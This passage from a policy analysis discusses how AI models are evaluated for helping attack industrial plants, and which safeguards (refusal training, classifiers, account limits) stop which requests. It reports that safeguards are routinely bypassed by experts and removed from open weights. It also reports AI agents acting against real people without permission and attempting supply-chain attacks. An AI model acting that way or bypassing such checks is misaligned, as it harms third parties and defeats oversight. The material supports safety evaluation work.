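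Booz Allen sells security services and benefits from striking results, but its finding agrees with the Cooling Tower results. The finding covers two steps in the chain and part of a third, since a model has to understand a piece of equipment well enough to send a valid command before it can move it. A test of whether a model could cause a release would also have to include a safety system and mechanical relief valves, and count an attack as a failure if any of them kept the material in.

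### Process knowledge and harm outside the site

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a shortage of knowledge has limited attacks on industry. Its main example is the intrusion at the Mexican water utility, in which Claude recognized the importance of a gateway to industrial equipment. According to the article, the developers of the ZionSiphon malware could not take this step themselves, and a model that can take it supplies "exactly the ingredient" whose absence has kept such attacks rare.

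The argument is convincing about control access but supports little beyond that. Recognizing a gateway on a network map takes some knowledge of industrial computing, but no knowledge of what is in the tank, what would happen if the temperature rose or which of the plant's protections would still work. The article also cites the security company Kaspersky, which thinks industrial firms are entering their technical problems into public models. If so, models may be getting better practice with real plants than any published test suggests, though nobody outside the AI companies can measure this.

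Evaluators could use hazard reviews to test process knowledge without writing an attack. Engineers already do these reviews, going through a design to ask what could go wrong and what would prevent it. The experiment could follow AISI's study of non-experts and virus protocols. One group of beginners would review an invented plant with a frontier model, and another would use only the internet. Process engineers would mark the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. If both groups did equally badly, the developer would have some evidence that its model adds little in case C. If the group with the model did almost as well as professionals, the developer could no longer assume that attackers' ignorance protects the plant.

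The result would still need careful interpretation, because finding a weakness on paper is easier than exploiting it. The insider has to act without colleagues noticing, and the real plant may differ from its drawings. Biological tests have the same limitation, since someone with a good protocol may still fail to produce a working pathogen, but developers use those tests to decide on safeguards anyway.

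The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker tool could support this kind of work. It tests how AI models perform in infrastructure scenarios, for both defenders and attackers. A user can change one component at a time, such as the model's instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or make a scenario gradually harder until the model fails. To study a toxic release from a facility, an evaluator could run the same simulated plant with one protection, then two, then three, to find how many the model can overcome. The result would be better evidence of the danger to neighbors than another score on an office network. The department expects utilities, grid operators and national laboratories to use Stormbreaker, so its first results may be about power supply instead of toxic material.

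Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model can increase the harm outside a site. This is probably the least important gap, because a model can't change most of what determines the harm. The number of deaths after a gas release depends mostly on how much the tank held, the weather, how close people live and how fast they get a warning. An evaluation still has to account for severity, because a simulated plant can only show that material escaped. To compare the result with a threshold such as 50 deaths, someone would have to estimate how far the material would spread and whom it would reach, which emergency planners do routinely for real sites.

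### What developers and nuclear agencies test

Developers publish much less about chemical and nuclear tests than about biology and hacking tests. OpenAI infers chemical risk from biological results, and Google doesn't describe its CBRN scenarios. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own because it prioritized biology. None of this shows how well a model understands a chemical plant, and a model's knowledge of viruses is a poor guide to its knowledge of equipment such as pressure vessels.

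Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, to assess nuclear and radiological risk. Under a partnership that began in 2024, NNSA staff test Claude models and give Anthropic only general measures and guidance, to protect classified information. Anthropic doesn't publish the results. This arrangement addresses OpenAI's point about classified knowledge, since the government can do the classified testing and tell the developer whether there is a problem.

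It is less clear that the arrangement would catch case D, because the published descriptions are about weapons. NNSA also runs programs to protect radioactive sources in hospitals and industry, so its staff know about sabotage of some sites. But the NRC and the companies that run civilian power reactors are mainly responsible for the security of those reactors. An evaluation of case D would need people who know how a reactor's safety systems work, people who know its computers, and access to a model without its safeguards. The Department of Energy's laboratories have all three within reach, if they are asked to consider plants as well as weapons.

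### Which safeguards respond to which requests

Developers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation and stop or flag certain content. They may also limit what a particular account can do, or check who the user is before giving wider access.

These layers protect better against some kinds of misuse than others. AISI found that companies had made most of their progress on biological misuse. In tests of two models released six months apart, its experts needed about ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Getting past safeguards outside biology was often much easier. One reason is that a company may build a monitor for only one category of request and rely on the model's own training for the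 others. AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so even the strongest safeguards only delay a determined expert.

Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier for nuclear weapons questions. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier could tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. It is meant to catch people who want to build a weapon while letting students, doctors and energy companies talk about nuclear technology. A question about how a reactor is cooled should count as harmless. If case D depended on such questions, a good classifier of this type would probably let them through, as it was designed to.

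Hacking requests face different safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of test attempts to get around the rules on cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests and monitors more of the user's history. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tightened the safeguards again and reserved the version with fewer refusals for approved security professionals.

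So cases A and D are more likely to trigger cyber safeguards than chemical or nuclear ones. This supports the cyber view, at least for attackers who need the model to do the hacking. But cyber safeguards are less likely to stop simple questions about known flaws, which defenders also ask.

Case B needs another kind of protection, because there may be no dangerous request to refuse. A user might give the model a harmless task, or a broad goal that doesn't mention a plant. Protection then depends on someone noticing what the model is doing. OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does in internal use, including its written reasoning. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply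 chain, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. None of these incidents involved a plant, but they make it harder to dismiss the possibility of an attack that no human chose.

### Process-safety questions and the insider

The insider in case C doesn't ask for a toxic agent or help breaking into a computer, so weapons and cyber classifiers probably wouldn't flag the requests unless the insider reveals the plan. OpenAI's stricter setting for risky accounts might help. The GPT-6 Astra system card says this setting covers "a broader range of dual use risks," which could include process safety, although its examples are mostly about hacking. The setting applies only after something has made the account look risky, and many insiders would have no such history.

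A developer could build a classifier for process-safety questions, but most of the questions it flagged would be harmless, because saboteurs are so rare among the people who ask how a safety system works. Suppose people ask a model a million such questions a month and 100 of them come from someone planning sabotage. A very good classifier might catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 1 percent of the rest. It would then flag about 10,100 questions, of which fewer than 1 in 100 would be malicious. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

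Biological classifiers also block some legitimate questions, and developers accept this. They can do so more easily because a pandemic could kill far more people than a gas release, and because few people outside specialist laboratories need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Process-safety advice has far more ordinary users, and a filter that made operators slower to understand a fault could cause more deaths than it prevented.

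That is a strong objection to blocking whole subjects, but not to every safeguard. A developer could look for combinations that are rare in honest work, such as interest in disabling several protections at one named site together with signs of a grievance, and have a person review the conversation before taking any action. A review burdens an innocent engineer much less than a refusal does. But it reduces privacy, and the developer would need a clear idea of what to look for, which is another reason to write a threat model for insiders first.

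Safeguards protect only the models on which a developer can enforce them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off the classifiers. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to industrial ranges, an open-weight model would be able to complete Cooling Tower between September and December 2026. However, AISI's estimate comes from other tasks and may not apply to industrial ranges. There is no estimate of the gap in process knowledge, because nobody has published the closed models' scores.
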